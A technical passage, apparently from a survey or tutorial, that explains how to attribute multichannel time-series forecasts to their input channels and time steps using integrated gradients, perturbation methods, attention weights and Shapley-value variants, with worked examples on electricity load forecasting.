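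Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 model calls are usually enough. If we evaluate the product's gradient at the end of each of 10 equal steps, each channel gets 3.3, and with 100 steps each gets 3.03. The gap between the sum of the two scores and 6 shows whether more steps are needed. A single step gives gradient times input, which *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) also describes as the special case that considers only $\alpha = 1$.

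The contributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline is $a = 2$, $b = 0$, the output still rises from 0 to 6, but only $b$ changes, so $b$ gets all 6. With a baseline of 1 for both channels, the output rises by only 5, of which $a$ gets 2 and $b$ gets 3.

| Method | Score for a | Score for b | Total | Amount to divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
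| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Replace with 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier, but electricity demand has no equivalent. Sarpong and Commey describe expected gradients, a variant that averages the contributions over many baselines drawn from the training data. This removes the need to pick one ordinary hour as the baseline, but the contributions then explain how the forecast differs from an average forecast.

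The straight path is also a choice, and it moves all channels together, so a holiday flag passes through values such as 0.4 that never occur in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but they note that averaging over several paths can satisfy the same conditions.

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. Deliveries follow this pattern when they depend on whichever is scarcer, stock (the first input) or trucks (the second). With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values average over the orders in which the inputs could move, and give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues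 call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Someone deciding whether to buy another truck would find the integrated gradients answer more useful, since extra trucks would not increase deliveries without more stock.

### Small perturbations with PAX-TS

Gradients require access to the inside of the network. Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, need only the model's forecasts. Their method makes small changes to the input and measures how the forecast responds. To change a series around time step $t$, it raises or lowers each value $x_i$ by a fraction that shrinks with distance:

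$$x'_i = x_i + \alpha \, w_p \, w_a \, x_i$$

$$w_p = \exp\left[-s\left(\frac{i-t}{w}\right)^2\right], \qquad w_a = \frac{\min(x_i, x_t)}{\max(x_i, x_t) + \epsilon}$$

The scale $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, $w$ sets its width and $s$ sets how quickly it fades. The position weight $w_p$ is zero for values more than $w$ steps from $t$, and the amplitude weight $w_a$ reduces the change for values very different from $x_t$. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The experiments use $w = 2$, $s = 1$ and changes of 1%, 5% and 10% in both directions. If a series is constant at 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the value at $t$ becomes 110, its neighbours become about 107.8, and the next ones become about 103.7. This smooth bump is more plausible than a single spike. PAX-TS can also change the mean, the variance or the trend of the whole window.

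The method then divides the change in some property of the forecast, such as its maximum or its value at 3 p.m., by the distance between the original and altered inputs. For the product, raising $a$ by 10% changes the input by 0.2 and the output by 0.6, so the ratio is 3. The ratio for $b$ is 2. Both ratios equal the gradients. Kreuzer and colleagues found in early experiments that the ratios hardly depended on the size of the change, which suggests that the forecasters were close to linear over such small changes. PAX-TS therefore has the same weakness as the gradient where a forecast has levelled off.

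When there are several channels, PAX-TS makes these changes at every time step of one channel and records how every step of every channel's forecast responds. It takes the absolute value of each ratio and averages over the time steps and sizes of change. Repeating this for every channel gives a square table of how strongly each channel affects every channel's forecast, including its own. With seven channels, 20 time steps and six sizes of change, one input window requires 840 altered forecasts. Kreuzer and colleagues report that the calculation generally took less than a minute per dataset.

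The table measures sensitivity, or how much the forecasts would change if a channel's readings were slightly different. Taking absolute values removes the signs. The entries also don't divide a forecast among the channels, since there is no baseline and they have no fixed total.

Kreuzer and colleagues applied PAX-TS to seven forecasters on ten datasets, predicting 20 steps from the previous 20. The forecasters ranged from a naive rule to TimesFM, a time-series foundation model. Only four datasets have more than one channel: Covid cases, influenza-like illness, exchange rates and ETTh1, a set of seven hourly series from an electricity transformer. On the first three, no forecaster did considerably better than the naive rule, so any table of channel effects for those datasets would come from models that had learned little of use.

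The worked example uses ETTh1 and iTransformer, a neural network that treats each channel's whole history as one unit. Channel 5 (counting from zero) had a stronger effect on the forecasts of channels 0 and 2 than those channels' own histories did. A more detailed plot for channels 5 and 0 has both strong positive and strong negative effects at different time steps, which are not visible in the averaged table. Nobody knows the true dependencies in these datasets, so the benchmark cannot be used to check whether the table is right.

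The printed perturbation formula is also written for positive values, but the benchmark rescales every input to a mean of zero. If the perturbation comes after the rescaling, a 10% increase turns a reading of −1 into −1.1, which is lower, and leaves a reading of zero unchanged. Anyone using the method should apply the perturbation in the original units or check how the code handles negative values.

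Kreuzer and colleagues also sorted the plots of input steps against forecast steps into six visual patterns. In 24 of the 60 combinations of dataset and forecaster (leaving out the naive rule), the forecast depended almost entirely on the last time step, and the average error was 96% of the naive rule's. Clear diagonal lines, which usually indicate a seasonal pattern, appeared in 12 combinations, with an average error of 42%. The difference may partly reflect the data, since strongly seasonal series are easier to forecast and tend to produce diagonals. But both patterns appeared on the same rainfall data, and there the forecaster with diagonals was much more accurate than the one that relied on the last step.

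### Learning which cells to disrupt

We can also search for the set of cells whose disruption raises the forecast error most, rather than testing one channel at a time. *Series Saliency* (Pan, Hu and Zhu, 2020), an early method of this kind for forecasting, gives every cell a mask value between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the cell unchanged and 1 replaces it with a noisy or blurred version. The method keeps the forecaster fixed and adjusts the mask to maximize the forecast error while keeping the mask small and smooth. The resulting mask serves as a heatmap of importance.

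This finds damaging combinations that separate tests would miss, but the mask values have no sign and do not add up to the forecast. They can also leave out a channel that matters. In the product example with zeros as the replacement, masking $a$ alone brings the output to zero. Also masking $b$ would enlarge the mask without doing further damage, so $b$ may appear unimportant. The smoothness penalty also links neighbouring channels, which makes sense for power stations listed by location but not for channels in an arbitrary order. Pan and colleagues drop this link when the order is arbitrary.

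### Attention and variable-selection weights

Some forecasters compute weights for their inputs as part of making a forecast, and it is tempting to read these as importance scores. The variable-selection layer described in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) first converts each channel's value at time $t$ into a vector $\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$. It then combines the vectors in a weighted sum:

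$$\tilde{\xi}_t = \sum_j v_t^{(j)} \, \tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$$

A softmax produces the weights $v_t^{(j)}$, so they are all positive and sum to 1 even if none of the channels are useful.

A large weight does not necessarily mean a large influence either, because each term in the sum is a weight multiplied by a vector, and the vector may be short. Suppose temperature has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, while demand has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 5. Temperature then adds a vector of length 0.08 to the sum, and demand adds one of length 1. Later layers may amplify or discard either one. As in GATSM, temperature can also affect the forecast through the weight on demand.

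Hertel and colleagues point out that the model has separate sets of weights for past inputs and for inputs known in advance. A channel that appears in both, such as a holiday flag, has two weights. Each set sums to 1, so a weight of 0.3 in one is not comparable with 0.3 in the other.

An attention layer compares units of the input and replaces each with a weighted average of vectors computed from all of them. In the Temporal Fusion Transformer, the units are time steps whose channels have already been merged, so the attention weights can suggest which times matter but not which channels. In iTransformer, the units are channels, but the weights don't reflect the size of the vectors or what later layers do with them.

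Ali and colleagues caution that attention weights do not directly measure a channel's contribution to a prediction. Later steps in the model can also matter a lot. Their Transformer's skill score (the share of events it caught minus its false-alarm rate) rose from 0.59 to 0.87 when they used only the last time step of its output instead of the average over a 12-hour window.

Defenders of the weights can fairly point out that they are part of the calculation that produces the forecast and need no extra computation. A weight near zero also keeps a channel's own vector out of the sum at that time step. "Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting" accepts that ordinary attention weights do not indicate importance, because the layer runs several attention calculations in parallel and each uses different vectors. Its model uses the same vectors in all of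 these calculations and averages the weights. This makes the weights easier to compare but still does not account for the size of the vectors.

Choi and colleagues trace a wider dispute about what counts as an explanation to two papers from 2019. Jain and Wallace cautioned against treating attention patterns as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation*. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention qualifies depends on the definition of an explanation and on the test used. On that view, attention weights may still describe one step inside the model, but a per-channel plot needs the effect on the final forecast.

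Practitioners use the weights as importance scores. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) finds that a model of river runoff gives its largest weight to precipitation, followed by shortwave radiation. The paper suggests that radiation ranks above temperature because radiation measures incoming energy more directly. This explanation is plausible, but the weights alone cannot confirm it. A direct test would replace the radiation readings with those from other dates, do the same for temperature, and compare how much each replacement increases the model's error.

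## How do Shapley values divide a forecast among channels and time steps?

The Shapley value divides the 18 in the demand example by averaging each channel's contribution over the two orders in which the channels can move from their baselines. Demand gets 8 and station A gets 10. These add up to 18 because the contributions in each order also add up to 18.

Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for sharing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. For a forecaster, the players are the inputs, and a coalition is the set of inputs left visible. Let $v(S)$ be the forecast when the inputs in coalition $S$ have their actual values and all other inputs have their baseline values. With $n$ players, the contribution of player $i$ is

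$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The square bracket is the change in the forecast when player $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, since there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it.

If we include station B, the demand forecaster has three players. Demand adds 6 when it joins an empty coalition (weight 1/3) or station B alone (1/6). It adds 10 when it joins station A alone (1/6) or both stations (1/3). The weighted sum is again 8. Station B never changes the forecast, so its contribution is zero.

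The baseline can also be the inputs from an earlier run of the same system, so that the contributions explain why the forecast changed between runs. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies the formula this way and is intended for banks' stress tests and loan-loss forecasts.

### What the axioms guarantee

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) lists as efficiency, symmetry, the dummy player axiom and additivity. Efficiency is another name for the completeness requirement that the contributions add up to the forecast minus the baseline forecast. The dummy player axiom requires a contribution of zero for any input, such as station B, that never changes the value of a coalition.

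By symmetry, two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition receive equal contributions. In the earlier example, hiding either stock or trucks brings deliveries to zero, so Shapley values split the deliveries equally between them, regardless of which one was scarce.

Additivity means that if a forecast is the sum of two models' forecasts, each input's contribution to it is the sum of its contributions to those two forecasts. Biccari and colleagues prove that any rule satisfying the four axioms must treat each output of a model separately. A 24-hour forecast therefore has 24 sets of contributions, one for each hour. Additivity lets us add these up to explain the day's total demand, but the day's peak needs its own calculation because it is a maximum, not a sum.

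All four axioms hold whichever rule fills in the hidden inputs, because they apply to the values of the coalitions. A marginal value function fills in baseline values regardless of the visible inputs, while a conditional one uses values that are likely given the visible inputs and can divide the forecast differently.

### Choosing the players

The axioms also don't specify what counts as a player. A player could be a whole channel, a time step, a stretch of one channel's history or one channel's value at a single time step, and this choice can change the total attributed to a channel.

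Suppose that air conditioning adds 12 to a demand forecast only if it was hot in both of the last two hours and today is a working day. The effect depends on two temperature cells and one working-day cell. If each cell is a player, the forecast rises when the last of the three is revealed. Each cell is last in a third of the orders, so it has a Shapley value of 4, and temperature accounts for 8 of the 12. If each channel is a player instead, each is last in half of the orders and has a value of 6.

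| Players | Temperature | Working-day flag |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 |
| Whole channels | 6 | 6 |
| Both channels as one group | 12 for the group | 12 for the group |

Adding up cells can also favour the flag. If one hot hour is enough to raise the forecast on a working day, and both hours were hot, the flag gets 8 and the two temperature readings get 2 each, for a total of 4. Dividing the forecast between whole channels still gives each channel 6.

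A channel's total across its cells also depends on how often its sensor records. If the forecast required heat throughout the two hours and temperature were recorded every 15 minutes, there would be eight temperature cells and one flag cell. Temperature's total would rise to eight ninths of the effect, even though the weather and the effect were the same. If whole channels were the players, temperature and the flag would still get half each.

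Using cells or whole channels as players gives the same channel totals if no interaction between channels involves more than two cells. Additive models such as NAVAR meet this condition, but we cannot assume that a neural forecaster does. Zhao and colleagues also point out that adding up cell values does not recover the whole-channel result, which is calculated by keeping all of a channel's cells visible or hidden together. Whole channels are therefore the natural players for a plot with one bar per channel, while cells are useful for finding which lags matter.

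The Owen value, an extension of the Shapley value to grouped players, can give both. It uses only the orders that keep the members of each group together. If the two temperature readings in the air-conditioning example form a group, the group gets 6 and each reading gets 3. *GRAIL* (2026) uses a two-level Owen value for time series, with features at one level and their regions of the series at the other.

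### From whole channels to cells

*ShaTS* (2025) can group inputs coarsely, treating each sensor or actuator in an industrial system as one player. It then computes 44 values regardless of the input window's length, so its running time stayed nearly constant as the window grew. Computing a value for each reading and then adding them up soon took longer than the one-second limit set for real-time use.

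*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) can treat whole channels, time steps or cells as players. The team developed the method for a bank's fraud detector, which reads a customer's past events. In the cases the detector flagged, the latest event accounted for only 41% of the score on average, so explaining that event alone would have missed much of the evidence.

TimeSHAP reduces the number of players by merging old time steps. It splits the history into an older part and a recent part and calculates their exact Shapley values, which takes four coalitions. It moves the split back in time until the older part's value falls below a chosen tolerance, then treats that part as one player. For cells, it keeps those that belong to both an important channel and an important time step, and groups the rest. In an example with 60 time steps and 10 channels, this leaves 13 players instead of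 600.

In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022) object that TimeSHAP assumes the oldest time steps matter least, which would be a poor assumption for a forecaster that relies on the same hour last week. TimeSHAP does check the value of the older part before merging it into a single player, but that value is a signed total, so two old readings that contribute +30 and −30 could cancel out and be merged into a player with a value of zero.

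WindowSHAP divides each channel's history into windows and makes each window a player. Each channel has its own windows in the original method, so we can add up the values by channel, though later papers sometimes describe the windows as covering all channels at once. With 120 hourly time steps, merging ten at a time reduced computing time by 80% compared with calculating values for single cells.

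WindowSHAP divides each window's value equally among its readings to give every cell a value. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025), which compares eight ways to segment a series, also adjusts for segment length. Without this step, ten readings that each inherited a window's value of 5 would add up to 50. Equal division preserves the sum but does not show which readings in the window mattered.

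The dynamic variant of WindowSHAP starts with one window per channel and halves any window whose value exceeds a threshold. As published, the rule compares the signed value, so a window with a large negative contribution would not be split. The sliding variant averages over overlapping windows, so its attributions can fail to add up to the amount being divided. For a linear forecaster with three time steps and windows of two, the middle reading's contribution is counted 1.5 times in the total and each end reading's contribution 0.75 times.

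*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) merges cells across channels as well as time. It groups statistically dependent channels, then divides each group's history into segments wherever its distribution changes. Each player is one group in one segment. For quarter-hourly data from an electricity transformer, this replaced 896 cells with about 24 players.

A worked example explains a forecast of the next-day return of the S&P 500, a US share index, around the time of a 3.63% fall in April 2022. The largest contribution, −0.009, comes from the 10-day and 20-day moving averages over the latest seven days. The dollar index and the oil price together contribute −0.006 over the latest five days, and gold contributes +0.005.

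These players preserve patterns that involve several channels, but they do not give each channel a separate value. If the two weather stations usually agree, the method may put them in one group. The group's contribution of 10 would be correct, but dividing it equally among the group's cells, as Kim and Park do when they compare methods, would give 5 to station B, which the forecaster does not use. The groups can also be surprising. In the share data, the day's opening, lowest and closing prices form one group, while the highest price is on its own.

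*TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) uses readable features as the players, such as last year's sales, a six-week average, the discount or a holiday, rather than parts of the input grid. It trains a second model, made of decision trees, to reproduce a forecaster's past forecasts from these features. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models, then calculates the features' Shapley values. For a seasonal forecaster that repeats the value from 52 weeks earlier, the explanation correctly gave most of the credit to that value.

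The contributions add up to the second model's forecast, so they explain the original forecaster only as accurately as the second model reproduces its forecasts. The second model's average error relative to the original forecasts was at most 2% for a forecaster that repeats the last value, but reached 16% for exponential smoothing on one dataset. Raykar and colleagues found that the error tended to grow with the complexity of the forecaster. They tested forecasters of a single target, some with covariates, and left forecasters of several series to future work.

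### Estimating the values

The exact formula needs the value of every coalition, and $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions. If each of 14 channels is one player, there are 16,384 coalitions, which a computer can evaluate. If each channel has 24 lags and every channel-lag cell is a player, there are 336 players and $2^{336}$ coalitions, or about $10^{101}$. Software therefore has to estimate the cells' Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

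KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the values by regression. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits

$$v(z) \approx w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if player $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fitted coefficients $w_i$ are the estimated contributions. The regression minimizes the squared error, with the weight of each coalition given by

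$$\pi(z) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|z|}\,|z|\,(m-|z|)}$$

where $m$ is the number of players and $|z|$ is the number visible. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match both exactly. Of the other coalitions, those with one player visible or one player hidden have the largest weights. With 14 players, each of these counts over 900 times as much as a coalition of seven.

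In the demand forecaster with two players, the coefficients must add up to 18. Demand alone raises the forecast by 6 and station A alone raises it by 8, and these two coalitions have equal weight. The Shapley values are the pair of numbers closest to 6 and 8 that add up to 18, which gives 8 for demand and 10 for station A.

Villani and colleagues warn that long input windows can make the calculation fail because the weights become too small for the computer to represent. With 336 cells, a coalition with half of them visible has a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-102}$. Sampling the coalition size first avoids the problem, because the binomial coefficient cancels when we add the weights of all coalitions of one size.

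Estimates can also rank features incorrectly in small problems. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared rankings from the widely used SHAP software with those from exact Shapley values for 3,200 inputs to classifiers with only yes-or-no features. The rankings agreed completely for 113 of those inputs.

The other common estimator samples random orderings of the players. For each ordering, it starts with every player hidden, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the forecast changes at each step. Averaging each player's changes over many orderings gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. The changes along each ordering add up to the forecast minus the baseline forecast, so the estimates do too, even when the individual values are inaccurate.

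Having fewer players does not always save time. GroupSegment-SHAP also samples orderings, and Kim and Park report that it was on average 3.38 times as fast as TimeSHAP. In a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, GroupSegment-SHAP needed about 800 model evaluations, against 111,000 for TempShap, but took 64.2 seconds against 0.5. It spent most of that time finding the groups and segments. Kim and Park find the groups once and reuse them, so part of this work is not repeated for each explanation.

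### How TempShap works

TempShap samples orderings of single cells and uses the negative squared error as the value of a coalition. For each input window, it works as follows:

1. Replace every cell with its channel's training mean and record the squared error of the forecast.
2. Restore the cells one at a time in a random order, recording how much each one reduces or increases the error.
3. Start again with every cell hidden and restore them in the reverse order.
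4. Average each cell's two results, then repeat with new pairs of orderings and average over the pairs.

With 336 cells, one ordering takes 337 model evaluations, so the usual 32 pairs of orderings take 21,568. Each evaluation produces the forecast for every horizon step, so explaining all 24 steps requires no extra evaluations. Zhao and colleagues average the absolute Shapley values to plot how much each channel matters at each lag and horizon.

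Averaging the results from an order and its reverse removes one source of sampling error. In the demand forecaster without the interaction term, demand contributes 6 to the forecast and station A contributes 8. Suppose the outcome is 120, so the baseline forecast of 100 is 20 too low. Restoring demand first reduces the squared error from 400 to 196, a reduction of 204, and restoring station A then reduces it to 36, a further reduction of 160. In the reverse order, the reductions are 256 for station A and 108 for demand. The average reductions are 156 for demand and 208 for station A.

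To see why one pair is enough for any linear forecaster, let $q_c$ be the change in the forecast from restoring cell $c$, and let $e_0$ be the outcome minus the baseline forecast. The value of a coalition is

$$v(S) = -\Big(e_0 - \sum_{c \in S} q_c\Big)^2 = -e_0^2 + \sum_{c \in S}\big(2e_0q_c - q_c^2\big) - 2\sum_{\{c,j\} \subseteq S} q_c q_j$$

A term with a single cell always goes to that cell, and a term with two cells goes to whichever comes later in the ordering. Cell $j$ comes before cell $c$ in exactly one of the two orderings, so averaging over both orderings gives each cell half of their shared term, as the Shapley value requires. This works for any starting order and any number of cells.

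Adding up cell $c$'s terms gives a simple formula:

$$\phi_c = q_c\,(e_0 + e_1)$$

Here $e_1$ is the outcome minus the full forecast. In the example, $e_0 + e_1 = 20 + 6 = 26$, so the two contributions are 6 × 26 = 156 and 8 × 26 = 208. For a linear forecaster and a single output, Shapley values therefore divide the error in the same proportions as the forecast. If the outcome is 104, $e_0 + e_1$ is 4 − 10 = −6 and both contributions become negative.

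Averages over many forecasts can still differ, because each forecast has its own factor. Zhao and colleagues tested nine combinations of dataset and model, dividing the forecast instead of the error. The top-ranked channel changed in one of them, a linear forecaster of exchange rates.

Averaging one ordering and its reverse does not give exact Shapley values when three cells interact. In the air-conditioning example, the last cell in each ordering gets 12, so the averages are 6, 0 and 6 instead of 4, 4 and 4. More pairs are needed, but they converge faster in this example than independent orderings.

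Zhao and colleagues measured the gain from pairing by comparing estimates with a reference computed from 128 pairs. On weather data from Jena, Germany, two independent orderings gave a relative error of 67% for a linear model, while one pair gave essentially none. For a recurrent neural network on the same data, pairing reduced the error from 60% to 22%, and using 32 pairs reduced it to 4%. Pairing did little for a Transformer trained on exchange rates. The error was still 36% with 32 pairs, so a plot of individual cells would be unreliable.

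### Can an irrelevant input receive a contribution?

Huang and Marques-Silva also object to exact Shapley values because they can give importance to inputs that are irrelevant to a prediction. They define relevance using sufficient sets of inputs. A set is sufficient if fixing its inputs at their actual values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is minimal if no input can be dropped without making it insufficient. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

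One of their examples has the same logic as a forecaster that chooses between two weather stations. It reads station A if a status flag is on and station B if the flag is off, and it outputs 1 (a surge in demand) if the station it reads reports cold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the flag is on, station A reports mild weather and station B reports cold. The flag and station A are enough to guarantee an output of 0. Station B is irrelevant by this definition, but its Shapley value is 1/8 when the calculation averages over all possible values of the hidden inputs.

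The 1/8 comes from coalitions in which the flag is hidden. Learning that station B is cold raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4 if no other input is visible, and from 1/4 to 1/2 if only station A is visible. These coalitions have weights 1/3 and 1/6, so the weighted increases are 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. The 1/8 does not violate the dummy player axiom, because station B affects the output whenever the flag is off.

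The problem can be larger than 1/8. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. An operator who took that value to mean that the feature was affecting the present output would be wrong.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose hidden inputs take fixed baseline values, with both stations mild. If the flag is on in the baseline, station B gets zero. If the flag is off, station B gets +1/2 and the flag gets −1/2. The second answer is reasonable when comparing with an hour in which the model reads station B, because the cold reading would have caused a surge if the flag had not prevented it. *The Explanation Game* (2025) likewise traces the flaws entirely to the choice of value function rather than Shapley's formula.

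Huang and Marques-Silva also count a zero for a relevant input as an error. This requirement does not suit dividing a forecast among its inputs. In the linear demand forecaster, station A is relevant at every temperature because changing its reading always changes the forecast, but its contribution is correctly zero when it reads its baseline of 10 degrees. Sufficiency also needs adapting for forecasts in megawatts, because guaranteeing the exact number would require fixing every channel that can change the forecast. A practical version would need a tolerance, such as staying within 1 megawatt.

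Later work replaces the value function so that an input gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proves that the new scores are NP-hard to compute even for a class of classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) also requires the scores to stay the same when the model's outputs are relabeled. That makes sense for a classifier, whose labels are arbitrary, but a score that ignores the size of the output cannot divide a departure of 14 megawatts among the inputs.

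## Can a channel be withheld from the model instead of replaced?

Most forecasting models cannot run with missing inputs, so Shapley software fills the hidden cells with replacement values. These can form impossible inputs, such as the calendar channel that Hertel and colleagues describe, in which Friday noon follows Monday midnight. If a model accepts incomplete inputs, the analyst can leave out the hidden channels and use the model's forecast without them.

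### Training a forecaster on incomplete inputs

Hertel and colleagues built a forecaster of this kind, called SHAPformer, by changing the attention layers of a Transformer. An attention layer gives each unit $i$ of the input a score $a_i$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}$$

Setting a unit's score to $-\infty$ makes its weight exactly zero, so the unit adds nothing to the layer's output, and the other weights still add up to 1.

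An ordinary Transformer might respond unpredictably to a withheld channel, because it was not trained to forecast from partial inputs. SHAPformer's training therefore hides each covariate and each past day of load with a probability of 50%. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out that when gaps are filled with zeros, a model trained with missing inputs learns to treat a zero as a missing value, while other models treat it as a reading of zero.

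For the German load data, the players are seven past days of load and six covariates. SHAPformer explains a forecast in 0.6 seconds using every combination of these 13 players. A standard sampling method, applied to an ordinary Transformer, takes 484 seconds because it treats all 2,184 cells as separate players and fills in the hidden ones 100 times. Grouping the cells accounts for most of the difference, since sampling with the same 13 players takes 3.5 seconds. SHAPformer's forecast error is about 1% higher than the ordinary Transformer's, and it takes about 13 times as long to train.

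The players are not fully separated. Hiding a past day's load also hides that day's covariate readings, because the model stores them together. Hertel and colleagues assume this hardly matters, since those readings mainly provide context for the load.

SHAPformer's explanations rank past load first, while those for the ordinary Transformer emphasize the hour and the day of the week. We cannot tell whether this difference comes from how the inputs were hidden or from what the two models learned. Hertel and colleagues also tested SHAPformer on artificial data generated from a known formula. Its importance scores were close to the reference scores, except for the month, which scored too low. But they designed the reference scores to account for dependencies between channels, which favours a method that does the same.

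### Explaining German grid load

Some time-series foundation models accept incomplete inputs as they are. Ansari and colleagues describe Chronos-2 as alternating between attention over time within each series and attention across series at each point in time, which lets it take any number of covariates. It also has a marker for missing values. TabPFN-TS treats forecasting as a tabular problem. Each past hour is a row, with columns for the calendar and the covariates, and the model uses these rows as examples to predict the load in future rows. Both models infer how the series are related from the input itself.

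Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, used this flexibility to explain a year of day-ahead forecasts for the grid operator TransnetBW. They divided the past load into four periods and added three covariates: temperature, sunlight strength, and a holiday flag that also marks Sundays. These seven players form 128 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all.

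The method hides a covariate by removing it from the input, and hides the oldest load readings by shortening the history. To hide more recent readings from Chronos-2, it replaces them with missing values, which the model converts to zeros and marks as missing. For TabPFN-TS, it deletes the corresponding rows. One explanation takes about 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and 367 seconds for TabPFN-TS. Both times are shorter than 128 full forecasts would take, because the models process the reduced inputs faster.

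The table gives each player's share of the total absolute contributions over the year.

| Player | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Load more than four weeks ago | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Load in weeks two to four | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Load two to seven days ago | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Load in the last day | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Holiday flag | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Sunlight | 2.7% | 2.7% |

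Past load accounts for 89% of the total in Chronos-2 and 87% in TabPFN-TS. The covariates matter most on particular days. The holiday flag lowers the forecast on a public holiday and raises it on the next working day, mainly during the day. On 2 May 2025, for example, the previous day's low holiday load lowered Chronos-2's forecast, while the flag raised it. The two models differ on ordinary Sundays and Mondays, when TabPFN-TS clearly uses the flag but Chronos-2 hardly does. Hertel and colleagues conclude that Chronos-2 infers the weekly pattern from past load.

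Below 15 °C, both models forecast a lower load if the day is warmer than the one before and a higher load if it is colder, which fits electric heating. More sunlight than the day before lowers the forecast almost in proportion, because rooftop solar panels then supply some of the electricity that would otherwise come from the grid.

Both weather contributions follow the change from the previous day, which may be partly because of withholding. When the temperature is withheld, the model still receives yesterday's load, which already reflects yesterday's weather. Restoring the temperature then mainly adds information about what has changed.

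### Small shares and large gains in accuracy

The covariates have a combined share of only 11% in Chronos-2 and 13% in TabPFN-TS, but adding them improved the forecasts considerably. The mean absolute error fell by 27.0% for Chronos-2, from 214.0 to 156.2 megawatts, and by 31.5% for TabPFN-TS, from 238.1 to 163.2 megawatts. The gains would probably be smaller in practice, because the models received weather data reconstructed afterwards instead of weather forecasts.

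The small shares and the large gains are consistent because they measure different things. A share measures how much an input moves the forecast away from the mean load, and most of that movement is the daily and weekly cycle. The accuracy gain measures how much of the remaining error the covariates remove. Suppose the mean load is 6,000 megawatts, the history adds 1,000, the covariates add 60, and the load turns out to be 7,100. The covariates account for less than 6% of the movement, but they reduce the error from 100 megawatts to 40.

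The 89% also depends on the choice of players. Treating the whole history as one player would let opposite contributions from its four periods cancel, which could give the covariates a larger share.

### The same calendar in different encodings

Analysts also have to choose how to encode a covariate as numbers. Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026) tested this choice on the foundation models Chronos-2, TabPFN-TS-3, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3 in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*. They used nine hourly datasets, including New York subway ridership, Madrid traffic and the TransnetBW load.

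They gave each model the hour, the weekday and the holidays in seven encodings. Three are conventional, such as numbering the hours from 0 to 23 and adding a holiday flag. The other four are target encodings, which replace each type of hour with the average past value of the target in hours of that type:

$$T_x = \frac{1}{|Z_x|} \sum_{t \in Z_x} Y_t$$

Here $Z_x$ is the set of past hours of type $x$, and $Y_t$ is the target at time $t$. For example, the encoded value for 9 a.m. on Mondays is the average of the target at 9 a.m. on past Mondays. For the same model, the worst encoding gave an error up to 9.9% higher than the best one on ordinary days and up to 83% higher on holidays.

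Kreusel and colleagues calculated Shapley values for two of the target encodings. The first puts the whole calendar into one channel and treats holidays as an eighth day of the week. The second uses one channel for averages by hour and weekday and another for averages by hour and holiday status. Across these encodings and the four models, the calendar's share of the total contributions was 20–34% on holidays and at most 14% on other days.

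With two channels, most of the holiday contribution went to the holiday channel in every model except TiRex-2. For one holiday in the Madrid data, TiRex-2's two calendar contributions nearly cancelled, and its forecast was too high. Across holidays, its average error was 1.26 with one calendar channel, 2.10 with two and 2.16 with none, on a scale where 1 is the typical error of repeating last week's value. A plot of its contributions would therefore depend heavily on the encoding, although both encodings describe the same weekdays and holidays.

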